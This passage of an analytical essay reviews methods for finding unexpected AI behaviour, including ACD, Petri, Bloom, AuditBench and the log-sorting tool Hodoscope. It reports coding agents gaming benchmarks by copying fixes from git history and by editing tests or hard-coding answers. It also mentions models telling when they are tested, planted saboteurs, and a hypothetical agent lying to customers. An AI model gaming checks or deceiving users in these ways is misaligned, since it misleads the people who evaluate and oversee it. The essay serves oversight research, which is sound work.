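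ACD also never replaces a stored task with a higher-scoring one. In the earlier example, the ramp-blocking robot disappeared because a similar robot was slightly faster. ACD can't lose a task that way. The drawback is that its archive keeps growing for as long as GPT-4o accepts new tasks.

### GPT-4o's taste in place of a grid

Lu and colleagues ran ACD three times, for 5,000 rounds each. A clustering program grouped the stored tasks afterwards.

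| Scientist | Subject | Tasks kept | Clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The first run cost $450. Its clusters include recipes, jokes, contract drafting and musical notation, none of which anyone had listed beforehand. Most of them would not have fit Rainbow Teaming's fixed risk categories. The search was still accepting about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals at the end, so it was still finding new tasks.

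GPT-4o's idea of what is interesting still shapes the archive, because GPT-4o checked the proposals in all three runs. It accepted 57% of Claude's proposals but only 27% of its own. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference in style to Claude's more "creative personality". The cluster names suggest another explanation. Combining "quantum" with another subject seems to have been an easy way to look new, like stopping at another empty spot outside the maze. Nine of the 46 clusters have "quantum" in their names, such as quantum-inspired music, quantum-inspired narrative and quantum-inspired linguistics, and these nine hold 633 tasks, or 22% of the total.

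Other research gives mixed support for using models to judge what is interesting. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared models' and people's ratings of how interesting maths problems are. The models' ratings partly matched people's, but only one model, Mistral 7B Instruct, came close to reproducing the range of opinion among people. A single yes or no from GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that people would have disagreed about the answer.

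How the question is asked also affects the answer. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) asked people and GPT-4o whether individual images were interesting, and both said yes to almost every one. ACD's checker was much stricter, presumably because it could compare each task with five neighbours.

### A closer look at the surprises

Lu and colleagues describe some of what ACD found. GPT-4o answered 10 to the arithmetic task above, and it gave eight symbols when asked for the next three in a pattern. Llama 3 8B repeated the same two deductions on a logic puzzle until it ran out of space. These models date from 2024, so the particular failures matter less now than whether ACD's method of finding them works.

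Some of the other examples are weak. In one task listed as a failure, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, but the word had a capital letter by that step, and a case-sensitive replacement would have left it too.

The most impressive success was a version of "Einstein's riddle", a puzzle about who lives in which of five houses. Lu and colleagues call it a new variant with 17 clues and say they couldn't find it online. But the version in their appendix has 15 clues, the same ones that *Life International* printed in 1962, in the same order and with the same solution. The puzzle was therefore very likely in GPT-4o's training data.

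Another success was on a task to identify a solid object from its front, side and top views. The side view was a rectangle with a triangle on top, which suggests a pyramid standing on a box. GPT-4o described a plain pyramid, which would look like a triangle from the side.

In two more successes, the answer belongs to a different task. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to write a sentence in the invented language Lojban, but the printed answer discusses Ithkuil, another invented language. In the other, the task was to design a language for the Resonants, a species that lives in dark water, but the answer is about the Chromavores of a gaseous planet. The scientist writes tasks in pairs, so the most likely explanation is that one task's instructions ended up beside the other's answer. The same mix-up may explain one of the listed failures, in which GPT-4o had to build a cipher from ten colour words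 but used ten animals.

People picked these examples by hand as the most striking of several thousand, and evidently nobody noticed the mismatches. This suggests that reviewers who see a strange behaviour may not recognise what is wrong with it. It is also a reason to show reviewers fewer finds and give them more time with each.

### The survey

Lu and colleagues used CloudResearch, an online survey service, to hire people who had used language models. Each participant saw a task from the first run and GPT-4o's answer, then said whether the task made sense, how hard it was, whether the answer was correct and whether the result surprised them. They had up to two minutes per task. They earned $0.25 a task and an average of $15.79 an hour, which works out at about 57 seconds per task.

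The paper doesn't report the number of participants. The survey cost $329.25 including fees, enough for at most 1,317 ratings, so it can't have covered all 1,330 tasks.

Participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their marks agreed with the automatic ones at an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of GPT-4o's passes that people also passed with the share of people's passes that GPT-4o also passed. For example, suppose GPT-4o passed 100 answers and people agreed with 83 of those passes, but people also passed 10 answers that it had failed. Then

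F1 = 2 × 83 ÷ (2 × 83 + 17 + 10) = 0.86

The agreement was lower on the hardest tasks, and the automatic marks were slightly too generous overall.

The survey was much less useful for measuring surprise. Participants called about 37% of the results surprising, a rate that would give nearly 500 surprises among 1,330 tasks. Lu and colleagues concluded that even experienced users had no shared sense of what a model should be able to do. They also asked the model to predict which tasks people would find surprising, but it sometimes chose trivial successes and missed failures that had surprised the researchers, so they chose the examples themselves.

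The published surprises are results that surprised three researchers, and nobody measured how surprising they were. A better survey would have asked participants to predict whether the model would succeed before they saw its answer. A failure where 95% of participants had expected success would then count as a real surprise, and reviewers could sort the archive by the percentage who predicted wrongly.

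Lu and colleagues concede that people already knew of failures like Llama's endless loop in small models. They argue that these were still genuine discoveries for GPT-4o, the scientist model, because its training data ends in October 2023, before that version of Llama came out. This argument is fair if the aim is to test whether ACD can investigate an unfamiliar model, but a reviewer wants to learn something that people don't already know.

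### The automatic report

ACD also writes a report so that people don't have to read all 1,330 tasks. GPT-4o names each cluster in up to ten words. The scientist model then picks up to three surprising successes and three surprising failures from each cluster, explains them and writes an overall summary. With 25 clusters, the report has at most 150 examples.

The report on GPT-4o is easy to read but not very revealing. Its summary lists legal reasoning and scientific communication as strengths and advanced mathematics as a weakness. The first surprise it lists is that GPT-4o could describe the creases left in a sheet of paper after several folds. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic selection is not yet as good as their own selection, and they recommend using ACD to supplement existing safety tests, not replace them.

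### One model in every role

In the first run, GPT-4o invented the tasks, attempted them, marked the open-ended answers, decided which tasks were interesting and wrote the report. The same error could pass through all five stages. For example, GPT-4o may set a task about a contract clause, answer wrongly that the clause is enforceable and mark that answer right.

The success rates fit this worry. GPT-4o passed all 41 tasks in the legal cluster, all 61 on dialogue and emotional situations, and all 32 on recipes. It passed only 55% in advanced mathematics and 70% in the main puzzle cluster, where code can often check the answer. A lenient judge could produce this pattern, but so could GPT-4o being better at contracts than at maths. In the survey, the share of answers that people passed fell steeply as tasks got harder, while the share that the automatic judge passed hardly changed. This suggests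 that the judge was lenient, though people who spent a minute on a very hard task may have been wrong themselves.

ACD can also overlook unjudged behaviour because it records only whether the subject completed the task. In the earlier example of a model that persuades lonely users to stop seeing their friends, the scientist might well invent a task that brings out such a reply. But the judge's instructions cover qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and depth, so ACD would probably record a warm and fluent reply as a success, and nothing would draw a reviewer's attention to it.

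Lu and colleagues propose using several scientist models to address blind spots. Their third run supports this, since Claude proposed many of the same kinds of task as GPT-4o and some that GPT-4o had not. Repeating a run with the same scientist probably helps much less, since three shorter runs with different random seeds gave roughly the same spread of tasks. Lu and colleagues present this consistency as a strength because it gives each model a stable "signature".

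However, changing the scientist affects only which model invents the tasks and writes the report. When Claude was the scientist, GPT-4o still judged whether tasks were interesting and graded the open-ended answers. A team that wanted to address this objection would also use different models as judges.

A scientist model also has to notice odd results, and current models are poor at this. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put 12 models in simulated worlds with altered physics, where, for example, heavier objects might fall more slowly. The models could run experiments, but nobody told them what to investigate. GPT-6-Astra discovered 16.7% of the altered laws and the other 11 models discovered none. The models never followed up some of the anomalies in their logs. Working out a law is harder than flagging an odd result, so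 these figures probably understate how often a model would notice something worth showing to a person.

### Investigator agents

Most later work on model-driven probing starts from a behaviour that people have named. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, describe work connected with Transluce, a non-profit research lab. They trained models, called investigators, to write prompts that make a target model produce a given behaviour, such as a harmful response or a false statement. The investigator learns to imitate the distribution

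p(prompt | behaviour) ∝ p(behaviour | prompt) × p(prompt)

The first factor on the right favours prompts that work, and the second favours prompts that are already likely. If one prompt produces the behaviour half the time and another a tenth of the time, and both are equally likely beforehand, the investigator should write the first five times as often. It should still write the second sometimes, which an optimiser looking for the single best prompt would not do. Part of the training also pushes the investigator towards new prompting strategies. The method therefore rewards diversity only among ways of producing a behaviour that somebody has already chosen.

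*ProbeLLM* (2026) looks for weaknesses more broadly. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which allows some exploration by dividing effort between branches that have already produced failures and branches it has barely tried. It also groups the failures into recurring types. Because it relies on verifiable evidence that an answer is wrong, it suits factual errors better than behaviour that people have not yet judged.

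*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* is the work most similar to ACD. It searches for new skills by evolving tasks and models together, but its purpose is to build models rather than to review one before release.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built Petri to explore a model's behaviour in long conversations. A person writes a seed, a short instruction describing a situation to try. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any software tools, changing its approach as the model being tested responds. A judge model scores the transcript. Petri can also rewind a conversation and continue it differently.

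Anthropic's *Petri* tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, help with misuse, and whistleblowing. Whistleblowing is an interesting find for a reviewer because people can reasonably disagree about whether a model should report its user's wrongdoing.

Petri's variety comes mainly from its seeds, not from a reward for conversations that differ from earlier ones. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now supplies more than 170 seeds. Petri can surface a behaviour that a seed's author did not expect, but someone has to think of the situation first. Anthropic had earlier tried for more breadth with a "breadth-first" red-teaming agent. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, it found several notable behaviours that went into the safety assessment of Claude 4.

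Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Models can still often tell they are being tested, a problem similar to that of Ofria's organisms, which behaved differently during his checks. Petri's second version added a classifier that detects unrealistic moves by the auditor, and an add-on to the third version runs tests with the instructions and software that surround the model in real use.

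*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures a behaviour that someone has already named. It has a model write scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, run them and score each transcript from 1 to 10. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's scores. A diversity setting controls how much the scenarios differ. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. The setting varies the situations in which Bloom looks for a behaviour such as flattery, but Bloom's results cover only that behaviour.

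Bloom's tests also give some of the best evidence that the choice of probing model matters. Gupta and colleagues gave a target model a hidden instruction to show an odd behaviour they call "increasing pep". With most models running the conversations, the altered target scored about six points higher than the ordinary one, but with GPT-5 the gap was about one point. A team that had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the target barely had the habit, which strengthens Lu and colleagues' case for using several scientist models.

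The anecdotes about evolved exploits lacked a test in which researchers plant a known behaviour and count how often a search finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench for this purpose. It contains 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models about these behaviours doesn't reveal them. A good score would show that an agent can find planted behaviours, but behaviours that arise by accident may be harder or easier to find. In a separate exercise with three planted saboteurs, Anthropic's automated auditor found only one, and a person found the other two by reading some of the transcripts.

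## Hodoscope and the sorting of agent logs

The person who found two of Anthropic's planted saboteurs did it by reading transcripts, but nobody has time to read everything AI agents do. One set of tests can produce tens of thousands of logged actions, such as opening a file or running a command. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, April 2026) presents a tool that suggests which of these actions a person should read first.

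Hodoscope sorts records of what agents have already done rather than generating new behaviour, and it works without a description of misbehaviour. Zhong and colleagues call this unsupervised monitoring. The tool points out distinctive behaviour, and a person decides whether anything is wrong with it. Two earlier tools, Docent and Inspect Scout, search logs for behaviour that an investigator has described or defined in advance.

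### Judge models and unfamiliar exploits

The obvious alternative is to have a judge model read every log. Zhong and colleagues tried this with an exploit from SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks coding agents to fix real bugs in public software projects. These projects use git, which stores every version of the code. In some copies of the benchmark, the stored versions included the later one in which the project's programmers had fixed the bug. Some agents listed the versions with the command "git log", found the fix and copied it.

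Zhong and colleagues showed one of these "git log" actions to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked it to look for suspicious behaviour. It called the action "a routine investigation step". When they described the exploit and asked again, it flagged the action immediately.

This example covers only one action and one judge. Programmers often run "git log" for innocent reasons, and Zhong and colleagues don't report whether the judge, once warned, would have flagged innocent uses too. But larger tests also found judges unreliable. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built 517 logs of coding agents for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, and about half of the logs contained exploits. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an average F1 score of 45% when it read one log at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Judges often excused an exploit because the user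 in the log had accepted the result. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that labelled 40 logs three times each was right only 36.4% of the time.

Judge models are more useful once people can tell them what to look for. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A model checked 731 logs from Claude Opus 4.8 for fixes that the agent had looked up. By its count, the agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the git history in 9%. When Cursor closed both routes, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A judge model can therefore count an exploit across hundreds of logs after somebody has noticed it once, and Hodoscope is meant to help people notice it that first time.

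### From log to map

The tool works in five steps:

1. Summarise: a language model describes each action in about ten words and its likely purpose in about ten more. It leaves out the names of projects and files, so that reading a file looks the same in every project.
2. Embed: another model turns each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers.
3. Project: a method called t-SNE places the summaries on a flat map and tries to keep similar ones close together.
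4. Compare: the tool estimates how densely each group of logs covers each part of the map. A group might be all the logs from one model, or all the logs from one version of a task.
5. Select: it ranks each group's actions, favouring those that are distinctive for the group and far from the ones it has already picked.

Step 4 uses a density difference. At a point p on the map,

Δ(p) = f(p) − [f₁(p) + f₂(p) + … + fₙ(p)] / n

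where f is the density of the group under review and f₁ to fₙ are the densities of the n other groups. Step 5 then gives each action x the score

score(x) = w(x) × distance from x to the nearest action already picked

The weight w(x) depends on the density difference at x. It is 1 for the largest difference, 0.1 for zero and 0 for the most negative difference, and it changes linearly between these values. The first pick is the action with the highest weight.

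Suppose a reviewer wants to know what distinguishes model X from models Y and Z. In this made-up example, the map has only one dimension to keep the arithmetic short.

| Action by model X | Position | Density X | Density Y | Density Z | Difference | Weight | Score after first pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies code from git history | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 1 | picked first |
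| Copies code from git history again | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Adds long comments | 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Runs the tests | 4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistypes a file name | 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The reviewer reads about the git history first and the long comments second. The comments are harmless, but model X writes them more than the others do. The second copying action scores low because it is so close to the first, so the reviewer doesn't have to read the same thing twice. If the tool ranked actions by how common they were in model X's logs, running the tests would come first. If it used distance alone, the mistyped file name would come second.

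Reviewers can read this ranked list or explore the map, which shows regions with a positive difference in red. They can click any point to read the original action. The *Hodoscope* documentation recommends the map for people and the list for automated work.

The summaries act as the descriptor. An agent that opens a settings file and an agent that opens a file of hidden answers might both get the summary "read a file", because the summariser leaves out file names. The summariser also has to infer why the agent acted, and it could give an innocent reason for an exploit. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan's post *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (2026) gives this kind of error as a reason to distrust judge models, which often accepted an agent's sophisticated excuse for an exploit. Hodoscope doesn't use a model to judge whether an action is acceptable, but it still relies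 on one to describe the action fairly.

### The Commit0 discovery

In the benchmark Commit0, an agent receives a real software project with most of its code removed and has to rewrite the missing parts. OpenHands, which runs a public ranking of coding models, uses it as one of five tests. Neubig (2026) explains in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* that the agents received each project with its full git history, so they could list the old versions, open the original code and copy it.

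Zhong and colleagues ran Hodoscope on logs from 15 models. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of git-history commands. They opened some of these actions and saw that the agent had looked through the old versions, found the original code and copied it. The whole review took less than ten minutes, and they read no more than 12 actions.

OpenHands told Commit0's maintainers, changed the setup so that agents received only the latest version of each project, and ran the tests again.

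| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

MiniMax-M2.5 lost more than half its score and took almost four times as long, which makes sense if it now had to write the code itself. The evidence that the other four models had been taking a shortcut is weaker. Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks and that each of these four solved two fewer after the fix. A model could do that by chance on a repeat run, although it would be odd for chance to lower all four scores. DeepSeek also got faster after the fix, so its runtime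 doesn't suggest that it had been taking a shortcut.

The vulnerability in Commit0 was new to the people who ran the benchmark, but users had reported the same kind of exploit on SWE-bench in September 2025, and Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes it on two related benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE. Anyone who remembered those reports could have found the exploit by searching the Commit0 logs for "git log". Hodoscope was useful because apparently nobody had thought to run that search.

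People can also disagree about whether the agents did anything wrong. Neubig blames the benchmark's setup and says the agent found an available shortcut. Jain points out that some tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses a project's history, so reading that history can be part of the task. A reviewer who sees the cluster still has to decide what this test should allow.

### Two known exploits

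Zhong and colleagues also checked whether Hodoscope could lead them to exploits that people had already found.

ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they cannot pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks and on the ordinary versions. The map separated several ways of cheating, including changing the tests, adding code for one special case, and storing hidden information so that a function would return the answer a test expected. The comparison was a fairly easy test for these reviewers, because Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench and knew what cheating on it looked like.

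The third set of logs came from iQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers had tested it on an outdated copy of SWE-bench that still had the fixes in its git history. Zhong and colleagues compared the model with four others. Only 79 of iQuest-Coder-V1's 4,006 actions involved "git log", but they formed a cluster that was easy to see on the map.

### Rank to first confirmed issue

Zhong and colleagues measured reviewers' effort by how far down the ranked list a reviewer would have to read to reach the first action that was itself misbehaviour, which they call the rank to first confirmed issue. A program with fixed rules decided which actions counted as misbehaviour, such as editing a test file on ImpossibleBench or reading git's history on the other two sets. They ran each method ten times, each time on a random half of the actions. The three sets held 63,703 actions in all.

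| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions in the reviewed group | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Actions in the comparison groups | 17,563 | 6,966 | 7,853 |
| Misbehaviour in the reviewed group | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Rank with Hodoscope | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Rank without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| Rank without comparing groups | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
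| Rank by distance alone | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Rank in random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

With Hodoscope, a reader reached the first problem within about four actions on average, while random order took 6 to 23 times as many. The difference is large where misbehaviour is rare. If k of n actions are misbehaviour, a reader checking them in random order reaches the first after (n + 1) ÷ (k + 1) actions on average. For ImpossibleBench, this is 26,376 ÷ 298, or about 89 actions.

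On Commit0, however, the saving was only five actions. Somebody reading MiniMax-M2.5's actions in random order would have reached a git-history command by about the sixth, but might well have overlooked it, as Claude did, because a single "git log" looks routine. The map also shows that this model uses git's history much more than the others do, which probably made Zhong and colleagues suspicious. The rank doesn't capture this benefit, because a problem counts as found once the action appears in the list, whether or not a reader would notice anything wrong.

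Zhong and colleagues did all the reviewing themselves. They describe their rediscovery of the SWE-bench exploit as blind, but they had built the tool. A better test would be to give the logs to programmers who had never heard of these exploits, let half of them use Hodoscope, and count how many in each half noticed them.

The ranks also apply only to a reviewer who starts with the right group. A reviewer of Commit0 who didn't suspect MiniMax-M2.5 might read the top action for each of the 15 models, and so might need 15 actions to reach the one ranked first in the table. Reading in random order would take longer by about the same factor, so the relative saving would remain about the same.

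Processing the 11,855 actions in the iQuest comparison cost about $35. Replacing the two models in steps 1 and 2 with weaker ones from 2024 gave average ranks of 2, 2 and 4, so a team could probably pay less without losing much.

### Spreading attention by distance alone

The row for distance alone is the most relevant to diversity-seeking search. Here the tool ignored density and always picked the action furthest from everything the reviewer had already seen. The average ranks were 11, 149 and 40, compared with 6, 91 and 29 for random order.

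Zhong and colleagues write that distance alone was worse than random order on two of the testbeds, but the averages they report are worse on all three. The results varied a lot between runs, and with only ten runs none of the three differences is conclusive. Distance alone also put fewer problems in the first 20 actions, with averages of 1.2, 0.1 and 0.3, compared with 3.3, 0.2 and 0.7 for random order. Overall, it was probably worse than random order.

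The likely reason is that an agent repeats an exploit that works, so its actions form a dense cluster. A method that spreads its picks evenly over the map takes few from any one cluster, and many of its early picks are isolated points, such as mistyped commands. Novelty search had a similar problem in the maze without outer walls, and novelty queries had mixed results in ReQueST.

This result is about the order in which people read existing behaviour. A search that generates new behaviour can still need novelty to escape a dead end, even if novelty is a poor way to choose what reviewers read first.

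Distance may also help when a tool combines it with other signals. Hodoscope multiplies it by the density weight so that a reviewer sees several kinds of distinctive behaviour instead of 20 copies of the same one. But Zhong and colleagues never tested the density difference without the distance term, so their experiment doesn't show how much the distance term helps.

### What the comparison group adds

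Without another group to compare with, a tool can measure only how common an action is. Common actions are mostly routine work, while unusual ones are mostly accidents. This explains why density without comparison worked on Commit0, where the exploit made up a sixth of MiniMax-M2.5's actions. On ImpossibleBench, the average rank rose from 4 to 62 because cheating was much rarer than ordinary work.

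Comparison alone isn't enough either. Zhong and colleagues also used HDBSCAN, a standard clustering program, to look for actions that didn't fit the other groups' clusters. They chose its main setting using the correct answers, which a real reviewer wouldn't have. Its average ranks were still 4, 20 and 87, the last much worse than random order. HDBSCAN didn't take into account whether actions were concentrated within the reviewed group, so an unusual action that happened once could rank as high as one that happened repeatedly. Hodoscope looks for actions that are common in one group and rare in the others.

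Deshpande and colleagues provide some independent support for comparing logs. The judges in their experiment did better when they saw several logs together, and better still when more of those logs were honest.

Somebody has to choose the comparison, and the choice determines which habits can stand out. If all 15 models had copied from git's history equally often, the density difference would have been about zero and the exploit would have looked like routine work. MADRID had the same weakness when all its reference policies shared a fault. A company that releases a new model could compare it with its predecessor, which would reveal a new habit but not one that both versions shared. New models may pick up new habits fairly often. In Jain's tests on SWE-bench Pro, closing the routes to known answers lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14.1 points but Claude Opus 4.6's by less than one.

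Very rare misbehaviour is also hard to find this way. If an agent deletes a customer's database in one run out of thousands, that action is a single point on the map and may not form a visible cluster. This is a serious gap for reviewers, because one such action can do more harm than a thousand copied answers. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that finding such cases would take further assumptions or a more targeted search.

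Another approach does not use a comparison group. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated grounded theory, a method that social scientists use to draw categories from interviews. Their tool, AutoTraceGT, labels what happens in each log, groups the labels into categories, and reads new batches of logs until they add few new categories. On three benchmarks, it recovered between 73% and 91% of the kinds of failure that experts had named, as scored by a judge model. It also found some that the experts had not listed, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

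A list of named categories is easier to read than a map, and it can include habits that every model shares. But AutoTraceGT helps a reviewer less in deciding which category to look at first, and it may stop reading before it reaches a rare behaviour.

### Turning a find into a rule

Once reviewers have judged a behaviour, they can add it to a judge model's instructions. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's map of ImpossibleBench, explained what was wrong with most of them, and added them to a judge's prompt. The original prompt already included an instruction to look for cheating and a rule that changing the tests was never acceptable.

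They measured the judges by AUC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen cheating log a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A judge that guessed at random would score 0.5.

| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with high reasoning effort | 0.967 | 0.926 |

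The examples helped the two weakest judges and hurt the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini. The last row understates the harm. When Zhong and colleagues allowed false alarms on 5% of honest logs, the examples cut the model's detection rate from 86% to 58%. They suggest that the examples made it focus on a few tricks rather than use its own broader reasoning. They tried only one set of six examples, so a different set might have worked better.

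CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, had more success with examples. It reported in late 2025 that its judge models did best with concrete examples of both what to flag and what not to flag. Zhong and colleagues' prompt had no examples of innocent behaviour, which may partly explain the drop.

CAISI also used disagreements between judge models to find unclear rules. It found one while reviewing logs from CVE-Bench, a test in which agents break into software through a known flaw. The instructions had barred agents from looking up further details of the flaw online, but CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the software's source code, as human researchers often do. It rewrote the rule to allow this and to forbid looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. It also added a rule that an agent must use the flaw described in the task, so crashing the target in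 some other way no longer counts as success.

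## What each search could distinguish and what it could miss

CAISI rewrote its rule because its judge models gave different verdicts on a case that the old wording didn't settle. Reviewers hope for finds like this, which don't fit existing categories. The table compares the six cases, and its last column covers such finds.

| Case | What varied | Descriptor | Fitness | Finds outside existing categories |
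| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolved programs | programs and robot controllers | usually none; for the six-legged robot, how long each foot touched the ground | score on the task | yes, such as organisms that behaved differently during the test |
| ReQueST | clips of behaviour in a learned simulator | for novelty queries, distance from labelled clips | high or low predicted reward, uncertainty or novelty, plus realism | no, since every clip got one of three fixed labels |
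| MADRID | starting positions in football | the ball's position and the reference policy | regret | no, familiar mistakes in unexpected positions |
| Rainbow Teaming | prompts | risk category and attack style | a judge model's choice of the more harmful reply | no, new prompts for listed harms |
| ACD | tasks | GPT-4o's opinion on whether a task was interestingly new | none | unclear, since it found new kinds of task but only marked answers right or wrong |
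| Hodoscope | nothing, it sorted existing logs | short summaries of actions | none, it ranked actions by how distinctive they were | partly, an exploit new to the benchmark's maintainers but known elsewhere |

MADRID and Rainbow Teaming selected for failure, so they found only what people already counted as failure. Evolution selected for success at the task, so exploits looked like suspiciously good results, and people had to decide what was wrong with them. This might be an argument for searching for success rather than failure, but the comparison is hardly fair because the anecdotes about evolution were chosen because they make the best stories.

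### Two policies in one cell

When two policies have the same descriptor, a MAP-Elites search keeps only the fitter one, which is how it lost the ramp-blocking delivery robot. This rule can also determine whether the search keeps a harmful policy or a harmless one.

Suppose a company trains chat agents to handle complaints. Fitness is the share of customers who close their complaint, and the descriptor records the average length of a chat and the share of customers who get a refund. One policy explains the refund terms correctly, and 71% of customers close their complaint. Another falsely tells customers that the refund period has expired, and 70% close theirs. Both average six messages per chat and refund 5% of customers, so they share a cell, and the search keeps only the honest policy because its fitness is higher. If 72% of customers had closed their complaints after being lied to, the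 search would have kept the dishonest policy instead, and a reviewer would have had a chance to notice the lie.

A longer search or a finer grid wouldn't solve this, because the two policies have the same measurements and so always fall in the same cell, which can hold only one policy. A third axis for false statements would separate them, but someone would first have to think of lying as something to measure. Adding axes also increases the number of cells quickly. With ten intervals per axis, three axes make 1,000 cells and six make a million.

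Saving a random sample of the discarded candidates is an easy precaution. If 1% of the discarded candidates involve lying to customers, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. None of the six cases included this step.

### Descriptors learned from people's judgements

People often find it easier to compare two behaviours than to name the axes on which they differ. Two teams published methods based on this idea in October 2023.

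QDHF, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, presents three candidates and asks whether the second or the third is more like the first. A learned function places each candidate at a point z on a flat map, and the axes of that map become the axes of the grid. If the person picks the second candidate, training reduces

loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

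where D is the distance between two points and m is a margin that the experimenter chooses. Suppose the margin is 1, the second candidate is 2 units from the first, and the third is 2.5 units away. The loss is 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5, so training pulls the second candidate closer and pushes the third away. The loss reaches zero once the third is at least one unit further off than the second.

DivHF, the method in *Diversity from Human Feedback* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025), also uses three candidates, but asks which two are most alike and which two differ most. If candidates 1 and 2 are most alike and 1 and 3 differ most, then

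P = exp(λs₁₂) ÷ [exp(λs₁₂) + exp(λs₁₃)]

loss = −log P

Here s₁₂ and s₁₃ are the similarities the model currently assigns to the two pairs, and λ sets how strongly the gap between them affects P. With λ = 1 and similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, P is 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap.

QDHF used 1,000 judgements for a simulated robot arm, 200 for a robot in a maze and 10,000 for a program that generates images. DivHF used 25,000 triples for simulated walking robots. Software, not people, made all of these judgements during the experiments. For the robots, a program measured the difference that the experimenters had decided was the right one, such as where the arm ended up. For the images, a model trained on about 20,000 human judgements predicted what people would say.

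Ding and colleagues tested QDHF on the robots by sorting its results into a grid with the correct axes and measuring coverage, the share of cells filled. They did this once for everything the search had produced and once for what remained in its archive at the end.

| Descriptor | Arm, whole search | Arm, final archive | Maze, whole search | Maze, final archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct axes, set by hand | 79.5% | 79.5% | 52.7% | 52.6% |
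| QDHF | 77.3% | 59.9% | 51.3% | 27.2% |
| Best result without judgements | 63.2% | 20.3% | 46.7% | 23.7% |

QDHF produced nearly as much variety as a search using the correct axes, a result Ding and colleagues stress. The final archive matters more to a reviewer, though. In the maze, the archive lacked almost half of the variety the search had produced, presumably because the learned descriptor did not distinguish between some finishing points, so only one of them was kept.

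The results for DivHF were also mixed. Its descriptor ranked all three pairs in a triple correctly 31% to 72% of the time, depending on the robot, compared with about 17% for guessing. But when Wang and colleagues gave MAP-Elites the correct descriptor instead, the QD-score was about 2.5 times as high on average.

### Judging differences in unfamiliar behaviour

These experiments show that comparisons can partly recover a descriptor that somebody already has. Nobody has the right descriptor for unjudged behaviour, so it is less clear that people's answers would help there.

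People don't have to foresee the behaviour. QDHF collects a quarter of its judgements at the start and the rest at three later points, using candidates the search has found by then. When all the judgements were collected at the start, on random candidates, coverage for the robot arm fell from 77.3% to 62.7%. So a team can show people strange behaviour as it turns up and ask what it resembles.

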